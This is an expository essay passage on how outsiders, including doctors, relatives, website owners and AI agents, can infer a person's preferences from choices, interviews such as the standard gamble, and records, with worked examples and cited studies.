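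Psychologists' findings about common mistakes can also be built into the calculation of a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there, although another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started. If she knows about both branches and makes no mistakes, her route can't be explained by a preference for doughnuts or for the café, because she would have gone to the nearer branch or kept walking to the café.

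The program can explain it with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which rewards lose value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. If a reward d days away has 1/(1 + d) of its full value, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). A person who at first prefers the $110 therefore switches to the $100 as the date approaches. Similarly, Alice sets out for the café because she prefers it from a distance, but gives in when the doughnuts are a few steps away. Her route then shows that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

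Evans and colleagues also tested the program on three trips by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a count of visits would have favored the doughnut shop. It did so partly because she had taken Beth's detour on the trip that ended at the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought that she preferred the café.

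With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, that result is compatible with an even split. The comparison also shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and people might be wrong. When other participants saw a single trip with no background, they suggested several explanations for Alice's route, including that she didn't know the nearer branch was open or that she liked the farther one better. The program assumes that Alice's real preferences are the ones she has before discounting, so it treats her wish at a distance as real and her craving at the shop door as a mistake. Someone who thinks that people should enjoy themselves when they can might say the opposite, and her route would not disprove that view.

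An outsider might learn more about a person's preferences from evidence about their thoughts. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has an excellent hand, but whose opponent is betting as if his were even better. She stays in the game. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce her opponent by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move either way, but an outsider who could see whether she based it on the cards or on his manner would know which goal she had. The outsider would still need to know which of her thoughts were about the cards, which requires some interpretation.

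### People who choose against the default

A frame is a feature of how someone presents options, such as their order or which one is the default, that can change what people choose without changing what the options are worth to them. *Which Way To Nudge?* (Goldin, 2015) gives the example of car insurance in the United States. In the 1990s, the default policy in New Jersey was cheaper and limited the driver's right to sue, while the default in Pennsylvania included the full right to sue. Drivers in both states could switch. If some drivers accept whichever policy is the default, an official can't tell from their purchases which one they prefer.

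The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for such cases. One option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule ranks the full policy above the limited one if a driver buys the full policy under both defaults, but it ranks neither above the other if she follows the default each time. The rule is attractive because an outsider who uses it never overrides a consistent choice and needs no theory of how people make mistakes.

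However, the rule gives no guidance about the people whom the default affects. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, show that the rule can never favour one frame over another if the two lead to different choices. If a driver buys different policies under the two defaults, her choices contradict each other and the rule doesn't rank the two policies. An official could resolve the contradiction by disregarding one of her choices, for example because a leaflet had misled her, but he would have to learn about the leaflet from something other than her purchases.

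Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, add that researchers usually see each person choose under only one frame, so they can't tell who is consistent. Their solution begins with people who choose against the default. Suppose 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% let it do so when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

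- The default doesn't change what customers want.
- The customers who see each default are otherwise alike, as they would be if the company assigned the defaults at random.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- The default never drives anyone away, so no customer shares her data only when sharing is not the default.

Under these assumptions, the 40% who opt in prefer to share their data, because they do so even when the default is not to. Likewise, the 35% who opt out prefer privacy. The remaining 25% follow the default. Of the consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53%, prefer to share. Among all customers, the figure could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the default-followers prefer to share, to 65%, if all of them do. This is called partial identification, because the evidence rules out some answers but leaves more than one possible. In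 this case, we can't tell whether a majority wants to share.

An outsider knows what a customer wants if she opted in. If she left the same form alone, he can't tell whether she is one of the 35 in every 100 customers who want privacy or one of the 25 who would have accepted anything.

The fourth assumption, that no frame ever pushes people in opposite directions, can affect whether choices reveal what most people prefer. Suppose that 40% of people choose A under each of two frames. With the assumption, these must be the same people, and 60% prefer B. Without it, they could be entirely different people. Only 20% would then choose B both times, and as many as 80% could prefer A, even though a majority chose B under each frame.

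To learn what people who follow the default prefer, researchers have to assume something about how these people resemble everyone else. Researchers might compare them with people of the same age and income who choose the same option whatever the default is. They might also put some people under time pressure, which makes them more likely to accept the default but probably doesn't change what they want. Researchers can then learn about the people who would have chosen for themselves without the pressure.

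Goldin and Reck applied their methods to records of pension plans that some employees had to opt into and others had to opt out of. A large majority of the consistent employees, who would make the same choice under either default, preferred to enrol. But how easily the default swayed employees was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol, so the consistent employees did not represent the rest. After adjusting for this, Goldin and Reck conclude that most employees probably prefer to enrol. Employees likely to leave the firm within two years were more likely to prefer not to enrol, so the majority's preference would be a poor guide to what a particular employee wants.

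### Two ways to miss the best hotel

Benkert and Netzer ask what an outsider can learn about a person if he knows exactly how she makes decisions and can watch her choose under as many frames as he likes. They examine two similar procedures in which a person overlooks the best option because of where it appears, and find that the outsider can help with only one of them.

A traveller might book from a website that lists four hotels: Ashton, Brook, Castle and Dale. She likes Castle best, then Ashton, then Brook, then Dale. The website's owner doesn't know this, but wants to arrange the list so that she books the available hotel she likes best. Some hotels are full on some nights, so over time he can see what she books from many different selections.

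Suppose first that she goes down the list and takes the first hotel that is good enough, and that only her favourite two are good enough. If both are full, she looks at the rest again and takes the better one. When the list is in alphabetical order, she books Ashton whenever it has a room, even if Castle has one too. If Ashton is full, she books Castle, and if both are full, she prefers Brook to Dale. She behaves as if her ranking were Ashton, Castle, Brook, Dale.

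Because the owner knows how she chooses, he can infer that Ashton and Castle are her top two and that she prefers Brook to Dale. But he can't tell which of the top two she prefers, because she books whichever is higher on the list. If he moves Castle above Ashton, she books Castle even if she prefers Ashton, so no arrangement can reveal her preference between them. He needs to know that preference because the one she likes better should come first. Benkert and Netzer prove that, for this procedure, no amount of watching would let him rule out even one order of the list as worse than another.

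Still, what he has learned would help a different outsider, such as a colleague who has to book a room for her. The colleague can avoid Brook and Dale, choose either Ashton or Castle, and be sure that she would be satisfied, though he might miss her favourite.

Now suppose the website shows two hotels on the first page of results and two on the second. The traveller looks at the second page only if both hotels on the first are full, and she always picks the hotel she likes best from the page she is on. Her ranking is still Castle, Ashton, Brook, Dale.

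The owner first puts Ashton and Brook on the first page. The customer books Ashton if it has a room and Brook if only Ashton is full. When both are full, she chooses Castle over Dale. The owner learns that she likes Ashton more than Brook and Castle more than Dale, but not how she compares hotels on different pages, so six of the 24 possible rankings remain. Every hotel is among the top two in at least one of the six, and none is among the top two in all of them, so he can't yet choose the best first page.

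Next he puts Ashton and Dale on the first page and leaves Brook and Castle for the second. Now he learns that she likes Ashton more than Dale and Castle more than Brook. Four rankings are left:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | Ashton | Castle | Brook | Dale |
| Ranking 2 | Ashton | Castle | Dale | Brook |
| Ranking 3 | Castle | Ashton | Brook | Dale |
| Ranking 4 | Castle | Ashton | Dale | Brook |

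Ashton and Castle are the top two in every row, so the owner should put them on the first page. The traveller will compare them herself and book the one she likes better. The owner has therefore found the best arrangement without knowing whether she prefers Ashton to Castle or Brook to Dale.

Each arrangement counts as one observation, although the owner has to watch several bookings under it to see what she does when different hotels are full. Benkert and Netzer show that two observations are nearly always enough for someone who chooses in this way, however many options there are. Three are needed only when the first page holds exactly half of the options and that half is an odd number, as with six hotels shown three to a page.

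With other decision procedures, learning the person's whole ranking can take far more observations, even when it is possible. The outsider may need nearly as many observations as there are possible rankings, which in the worst case means 23 for four options and 3,628,799 for ten.

All these results assume that the owner knows which procedure the traveller uses, and her bookings may not show it. Suppose she books Ashton when the list is alphabetical and Castle when it is reversed. She might take the first good hotel she sees. Or she might choose well from one list and be confused by the other, in which case she prefers Ashton if the reversed list confuses her and Castle if the alphabetical one does. Benkert and Netzer suggest looking at other evidence, such as eye movements or which pages a person opens. A record showing that she never opened the second page would be good evidence that she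 hadn't compared all four hotels.

Experience might also make choices more informative. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) explores the assumption that people stop making mistakes about options once they have tried them, which allows an outsider to infer their ranking of the options from their choices. If so, the bookings of a traveller who had stayed at all four hotels would be a better guide to her preferences than those of a newcomer. Experience would not help with a choice people make only once, such as whether to have a cancer operation.

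### Is there always a preference to find?

Much of this work treats departures from rational choice as mistakes, and tries to find the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticizes that approach. One reason to doubt it is that people, like the patient with no exact d, may have gaps in their preferences that correct reasoning would not fill. If the traveller has such a gap between Ashton and Castle, there is no ranking of the two for the owner to find.

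Some people have standards by which they judge their own choices to be mistaken. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule that a person had endorsed, the researchers gave that person a chance to reconsider. Many people changed their choices to fit the rule. These people's original choices alone would have misled anyone trying to learn what they wanted.

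## Asking the person, and what an answer is worth

An outsider who can't learn enough from someone's past choices can often ask her what she wants, but an answer in ordinary words may be too vague. If the cancer patient tells his doctor that he would mind the side effect "quite a lot", his d might be 0.10, which makes surgery best, or 0.50, which makes surveillance best.

### The standard gamble

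The standard gamble is an interview method that measures how bad an outcome is by the risk of death a person would accept to avoid it. In the usual version, which *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes, a person imagines choosing between living in a particular state of health for certain and taking a gamble that results in either perfect health or immediate death. The utility of that state is the lowest chance of perfect health at which she would take the gamble.

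Few people could name that risk straight away, so interviewers approach it in steps. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* reports interviews about the possible results of breast reconstruction. The interviewer demonstrated the method with blindness as an example, then offered each patient a gamble with a 100% chance of the best result. The interviewer lowered that chance until the patient preferred an intermediate result for certain, and repeated this for each of the seven intermediate results.

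The doctor in the surgery example needs only one step, at the threshold of 1/6. She can ask her patient to imagine that he has the side effect for life, and that a pill would cure it but kill one in six people who take it. He should choose surveillance if he would take the pill, and surgery if he wouldn't.

### How much a question is worth

The value of a question is the amount by which an outsider expects the answer to improve the decision, measured in the person's utility. Suppose the doctor thinks her patient is equally likely to have a d of 0.05 or 0.40. If she doesn't ask, surveillance is the better choice on average. If she asks and he answers reliably, she can give him the right treatment in either case:

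| | d = 0.05 | d = 0.40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always surgery | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Always surveillance | 0.895 | 0.86 | 0.8775 |
| Ask, then choose | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.895 |

The question is therefore worth 0.895 − 0.8775 = 0.0175. On this scale, asking does him as much good on average as cutting his risk of death by 1.75 percentage points.

Now suppose he gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whichever d he has. If he refuses the pill, there is an 80% chance that his d is 0.05, and surgery is worth 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.902. If he accepts it, surveillance is worth 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.895 = 0.867. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 0.8845 and the question is worth only 0.007, three-fifths less than if he always answered correctly.

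If his answers were right less than two-thirds of the time, asking him would not help. A man with a d of 0.40 loses 0.07 if the doctor wrongly recommends surgery, while a man with a d of 0.05 loses only 0.035 if she wrongly recommends surveillance. With answers that unreliable, she should recommend surveillance even to a patient who refuses the pill.

Even a perfectly reliable answer is worthless if it can't change the recommendation. If the doctor already knows that her patient's d is above 1/6, she doesn't need to ask whether it is also above 0.5, because her recommendation would be the same either way.

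### Choosing the next question

Most decisions involve more than one unknown. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied pregnant women deciding whether to have a test for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Both tests then available raised the risk of miscarriage, and the one that was more accurate and possible earlier in pregnancy raised it more. The decision had 108 possible outcomes, counting the test, its result and what happened afterwards. A full standard gamble on each would have taken hours. Many clinicians instead used one set of utilities for everyone, and so recommended testing to all women over 35.

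Chajewska and colleagues wrote a program that uses a patient's answers to choose its next question. It starts with the utilities of earlier patients, which it uses to estimate how likely a new patient is to have particular preferences. It works out the best plan from that information, calculates the value of each question it could ask, and asks the most valuable one. After the patient answers, it rules out the utilities that don't fit her answer and repeats these steps. It stops when the utility she can expect to lose by following its current recommendation instead of the plan that is best for her falls below a preset limit.

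Each question specifies an outcome and a risk, so there are infinitely many possible questions. But the researchers prove that, if a woman's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable risk to ask about is always one at which two plans are equally good. In the surgery example, that risk is 1/6. There is no reason for the program to determine a woman's exact utility for one outcome before asking about another.

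The researchers tested the program on the recorded utilities of 51 women. With a looser limit, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations led to an average loss of 0.01 to 0.04 in utility. With a stricter limit, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. A few women lost much more, up to 0.28 under the looser limit. The program had an easier task than a real interviewer because its answers came from the recorded utilities, so nobody misunderstood a question or changed her mind. One wrong answer from a real patient could make it permanently rule out her true preferences.

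An outsider can also choose questions without knowing how common different preferences are. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose standard gamble questions that reduce the largest loss a person could suffer from the final choice. If the patient's d could be anything from 0 to 1, he could lose up to 0.05 by having surveillance. If the doctor asks about a one-in-ten risk and the patient reliably accepts it, he could lose at most 0.02. Asking about a one-in-six risk instead reduces the possible loss to zero.

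A limit set in advance doesn't account for how much trouble a question causes. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* proposes ignoring any information that is more trouble to get than it is worth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI assistants that receive ambiguous requests. Its assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement in its work outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying. In one test, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant were about as accurate, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

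The assistant also asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards. A waiter unsure whether a customer wants milk can bring some and take it away again, but a surgeon can't undo an operation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users, so the results don't show how patient or consistent real people would be.

Both programs look only one question ahead, so they can stop asking too soon. Suppose the doctor would change her recommendation only if her patient both dreads check-ups and hardly minds the side effect. Neither answer alone could change her recommendation, so a program of this kind would value each question at zero and ask neither, even if asking both would be well worth the time.

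### The value of asking every patient

Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, made a similar calculation for all 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States. They estimated that giving each man the treatment that was cost-effective under his own preferences would be worth about $70 million a year, while finding out which treatment was cost-effective on average would be worth only $0.7 million.

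A small change to the surgery example shows how the difference can be so large. If half of patients have a d of 0 and the other half a d of 1/3, surgery and surveillance both have an average utility of 0.883, so a hospital would gain nothing by finding out which was better on average. But if it asked its patients and gave each half the treatment that suited them, the average would rise to 0.908.

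The $70 million counts the costs of treatment as well as the benefits to patients, and Basu and Meltzer found that almost all of it disappears if those choosing the treatment ignore the costs. For example, a man might slightly prefer a treatment that costs $20,000 more than the alternative, although the improvement is worth only $2,000 to him. He wouldn't pay the difference himself, but he would choose the treatment if his insurer paid. He would be better off, but others would pay $18,000 more than the improvement is worth to him. So an outsider who cares only about what is best for the patient could still have good reason to ask, even when asking has almost no value to society.

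The estimate is also only of a potential benefit. Doctors already know something about what their patients want, and Basu and Meltzer say future studies should account for this. Interviews also take up doctors' time.

Asking patients may help less in other diseases. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2012) applied the same method to glaucoma, an eye disease, and estimated the total value of tailoring treatment at €580 per patient. Very little of this came from things doctors could know about a patient when choosing the treatment. A test that predicted how quickly the disease would progress could be worth up to €130 per patient, but doctors could not learn this by interviewing the patient.

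### Different questions, different answers

The invented patient's answers were right 80% of the time. The reliability of real answers is hard to measure because researchers can't check them against a person's true utilities. They can only check whether the answers agree with each other, and the answers often don't. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different interview methods give very different results for the same person. Even with the standard gamble, the result depends on the order in which the interviewer goes through the risks.

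Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, using 97 students in Rotterdam. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The time trade-off asked how many years of perfect health would be as good as those 20 years of illness. For the mildest of three conditions, the average answer was equivalent to 13.3 healthy years, which gives a utility of 0.665 and a d of 0.335. The standard gamble gave a d of 0.25 for the same condition. Twenty-nine students rated a milder condition as worse than a more severe one at least once.

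The researchers suspected two causes. One is loss aversion, which means giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. The typical student gave twice as much weight to losing years of life as to gaining them. The other is that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. When the researchers measured both tendencies in each student and corrected for them, along with students' tendency to value some years of life more than others, the two methods no longer differed significantly. But the correction also raised the standard gamble's d for the mildest condition from 0.25 to 0.49. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right, and Lipman and colleagues say that such low utilities need more research.

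Loss aversion could lead the doctor to recommend the wrong treatment. Suppose her patient gives losses twice the weight of gains and treats life with the side effect as his starting point. Taking a pill with a risk of death r would give him a 1 − r chance of gaining d and an r chance of losing 1 − d. He is indifferent when (1 − r) × d = 2 × r × (1 − d), so d = 2r/(1 + r). He would therefore refuse a one-in-six risk if his d was below 2/7, and the doctor would wrongly send him to surgery if it was between 1/6 and 2/7. This mistake would leave him worse off by just under 0.036 at most. If she knew about his loss aversion, she could ask about a one-in-eleven risk instead, because that is the most he would accept if his d were exactly 1/6.

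This assumes that loss aversion distorts his answer. If, after thinking it over, he still cares more about keeping what he has than about improving it, the doctor would override his preferences by correcting for loss aversion. Lipman and colleagues take no position on whether loss aversion is irrational.

Answers can also contradict each other. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets such as a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $80. Many people would rather play the first bet but ask for a higher price to sell the second, a pattern called preference reversal. An agent picking a bet for such a person would pick the first if he had asked her to choose, and the second if he had asked her for prices. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, while people choosing focus more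 on their chance of winning.

### Preferences formed during the interview

Slovic and others concluded that people often don't have a preference ready to report, and construct one when asked. The patient described earlier, who would accept a 10% risk of death to escape the side effect but not a 25% risk, is likely to do this. Even if he answers honestly, the interviewer's recommendation will depend on where she starts. If she starts with a tiny risk and raises it until he hesitates, she will stop at 10% and recommend surgery. If she starts at 50% and lowers the risk until he is no longer sure he would refuse, she will stop at 25% and recommend surveillance.

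An interviewer who tries both orders can find that he has no settled view between 10% and 25%. She then knows that his preferences don't favour either treatment, and can tell him so instead of presenting one answer as what he really wants.

It can be fine for someone to form a preference during an interview. If a man has never thought about a side effect, and the doctor explains what living with it involves and gives him time to think, his answer may be closer to his informed preferences than anything he could have said before. The answer is less trustworthy if it depends on something irrelevant, such as which risk the doctor mentioned first.

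People also tend to be most unsure of their answers when a mistake would matter least. Chajewska and colleagues note that people make the most mistakes when the risk in the question is close to the highest they would accept, and the fewest when it is far from it. A man with a d of 0.16 might easily give the wrong answer about a one-in-six risk, but he would lose only 0.002 by having surveillance instead of surgery. In their test, the first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, so it should have been easy to answer. By the third question, the average distance was 0.13. This pattern doesn't protect against a bias like loss aversion, which can skew even confident answers.

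### Experiences that change what a person wants

Some questions are hard to answer however well the interviewer asks them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone with one chance to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. Becoming one would also change what she cares about. Paul argues that having a first child is similar, because a woman without children can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and becoming one might change her preferences. If an adviser asks how good parenthood would be for her, she has to guess, using preferences she may not keep.

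A woman deciding whether to have children can ask parents, or read studies of how satisfied they are, but the average parent may be unlike her. People also often come to prefer the life they have. If parents are glad they had children and childless people are glad they didn't, their answers don't tell her which life to choose.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that she can treat her future preferences as one more thing she is uncertain about, and give some weight to what she wants now and some to what she would want later. The same approach could apply to the cancer patient. Suppose his d is 0.40 now but would fall to 0.05 if he lived with the side effect for a year. If his later preferences get a weight of w, the average is 0.40 − 0.35w. Surgery is best if this average is below 1/6, which requires w to be more than two-thirds. Otherwise surveillance is best. Asking him for his d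 can't settle what w should be. The calculation also assumes that 0.05 on his later scale means the same as 0.05 on his present one, and it isn't obvious how to check that.

Paul suggests asking instead whether the woman wants to find out what parenthood is like and to become whoever it would make her. She may know this before she can know what parenthood is like, so an adviser can ask her now. The question works better for parenthood than for a side effect that nobody would choose to have just to find out what it's like.

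### Telling an AI agent or showing it

If people struggle to describe what they want, an outsider might do better by looking at what they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They also decided whether another agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions. Any decision, including the agents', could determine a cash bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

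The agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. The agent that saw a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, the agent that read the written instructions predicted 71%, and an agent with no information about the person predicted 65%. An agent that saw only two choices did as well as the one that read the instructions, as long as those choices weren't too easy.

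The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. Both kinds of information helped only modestly, since the model could already predict nearly two-thirds of the choices without knowing anything about the person. The test also favours past choices to some extent, because it counts a prediction as correct only if it matches what the person went on to choose. If someone wrote that she wanted the highest average payment and then misjudged which lottery offered it, the test would mark an agent wrong for following her instructions.

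The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write, not because words can't describe such preferences. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an agent that read only those instructions predicted 73% of the new choices, which was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the agent that saw the 13 choices themselves.

Choices had the largest advantage over written instructions for people whose preferences did not fit expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so according to the theory she should still prefer the option with the smaller prize. Both agents did worse the more often people's choices showed patterns like this, but the agent with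 written instructions got worse faster. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences may have more parts, which makes them harder to put into words.

An agent given a person's choices did better for 46% of people, an agent given their instructions did better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who picked the agent with their instructions expected it to be more accurate, but on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent with their choices were right on average that it would be more accurate, but they greatly overestimated the difference. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that served them better, which is not significantly more than chance.

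An agent could use both kinds of information, but it would have to decide what to do when they conflict. The two agents made different predictions for about a quarter of the new choices. In these cases, when Claude had both the instructions and the earlier choices, it followed the instructions 67% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases, so what an agent chose for someone who had provided both depended partly on which model she used.

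## Predicting what a person would want from other people and from records

A patient in a coma can't choose a treatment or answer questions about it. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

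### Relatives who decide for patients

A surrogate is someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them. If the patient didn't name one, most American states direct doctors to the next of kin, in a fixed order. The law usually asks surrogates to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would make if she could. S's husband should ask what S would choose, even if he would choose something else for himself. If he knew nothing about her wishes or values, he would have to decide what was in her best interests instead.

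Researchers can't check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so they study people who can still answer. They might ask a patient to imagine that she has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake up. They then ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time.

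Surrogates whom the patients had picked were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate, which fits the earlier example of doctors who misjudged what breast cancer patients wanted.

Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make the surrogates in the review more accurate either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reviews studies of patients imagining dementia and similar conditions, includes two exceptions. In one, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. The median accuracy across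 all the studies in that review was 71%.

### What a simple guess would achieve

An accuracy of 68% is better than the 50% that a coin toss would achieve, but a surrogate can beat a coin toss without knowing what the particular patient wants. If 70% of patients want a treatment, a surrogate who says yes at random 70% of the time will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, and one who always says yes will be right in 70%. If patients are evenly divided, a surrogate who always says yes will be right in only 50%. So one can't tell how much surrogates know from their accuracy alone.

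*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* provides an extreme example. It asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers:

| | Patient would accept | Patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted acceptance | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted refusal | 4 | 1 |

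The surrogates were right about 192 patients, or 96%. Predicting that every patient would accept the drug would have been right about 195. Only five patients would have refused it, and the surrogates identified one of them. Five people are too few to show how well relatives recognise unusual patients in general, but the table shows that surrogates can be highly accurate while knowing very little about how patients differ from one another. A measure called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 here, and −0.02 in one version of the question about whether the patient would join a trial of experimental treatment.

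*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz et al., 2007) compared how well a simple rule and surrogates predicted what patients would want. Surveys had shown that most Americans would refuse life-saving treatment if it would leave them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. The rule therefore predicted that a patient would want treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of being able to do these things, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases.

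The researchers could test the rule on only some of the scenarios from the earlier studies. They think these were easier than the rest, which would explain why surrogates scored 78% instead of 68%. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet relatives were no more accurate on average, despite having lived with the patient for years. The relatives and the rule may still have been right about different patients. For example, the rule is always wrong about someone who wants life support in a permanent coma, but her sister might know that she wants it.

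### Answering for oneself

Relatives sometimes make mistakes because of projection, assuming that another person wants what they would want themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may have come from different attitudes to risk. A man may know that his wife would hate to live with severe brain damage, yet accept a greater risk of it on her behalf than she would.

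Projection isn't always unreasonable. Someone who knows nothing else about a patient can treat his own preference as a survey of one person. But if 70% of people want a treatment, two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time, so he would do better to find out what most people want and predict that. Married couples may agree more often than strangers, which would make projection more accurate for them. (Projection can also affect people who restrict what others may choose.)

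Choosing a present requires the same kind of prediction, with less at stake. For *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students to estimate what their presents had cost and what the presents were worth to them, apart from sentimental value. He estimated that the presents were worth between a tenth and a third less to the students than the givers had paid. Presents from friends and partners lost the least value, while those from grandparents, aunts and uncles lost the most. This suggests that people choose better when they know the recipient's tastes.

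Other economists disputed the estimate. The students had to guess the prices, and a similar survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found that people on average valued their presents at more than they cost. Critics also argued that sentimental value is a large part of why people give presents. That is a good objection to calling Christmas wasteful, but it matters less for judging how well givers predict preferences. A student may treasure a scarf because her grandmother chose it, even though her grandmother was wrong about the colour.

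### When a stranger's report is the better guide

Other people can sometimes predict a person's reaction better than she can. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some women saw the man's profile and photograph. Others saw only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's errors were about half as large, although most women expected the profile to be more useful.

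This method works when people react alike. Suppose two women's ratings of the same man differ by an average of 10 points out of 100, while a woman who predicts her own enjoyment from his profile is off by an average of 20. The other woman's rating is then the more accurate prediction. But one viewer's rating would be nearly useless for predicting another's reaction to a film that half the audience loves and half hates. The experiment compared a stranger's report with a forecast based on a short profile, so it doesn't show that strangers know more about a woman's tastes in general than she does.

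People also sometimes prefer what they would enjoy less. A woman may choose to sit with a dying friend instead of going to a party, knowing that she would enjoy the party more. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons. A doctor could ask hundreds of people how they felt after a transfusion and accurately predict how a Jehovah's Witness would feel physically, but he couldn't learn from their reports whether she would consent to one. Death is a possible outcome of many medical decisions, and nobody can report what it is like to have died.

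Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, nevertheless treat predicting a patient's preferences as predicting how she would rate her quality of life after treatment. They argue that if we knew this rating, we could know whether she would want the treatment. This assumes that quality of life is what she cares about, and that her later ratings should count. The invented cancer patient who would get used to the side effect within a year might report after treatment that he was doing well, even though he would have chosen surveillance beforehand.

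Such ratings are hard to predict. Balch and colleagues reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their health, pain or satisfaction after events such as knee surgery. Programs like these are often judged by the chance that they give a higher score to a patient who had a particular result than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and the best programs in these studies averaged 0.78. In studies that compared sources of information, patients' own ratings from before treatment were among the most useful.

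### A predictor built from people like the patient

The simple rule was as accurate as surrogates, but it made the same prediction for every patient in the same condition. A Patient Preference Predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler described in detail in 2014, would also use what is known about the patient. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, values and other characteristics, and which treatments they would want in various situations. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's details and see what proportion of similar people would want the treatment.

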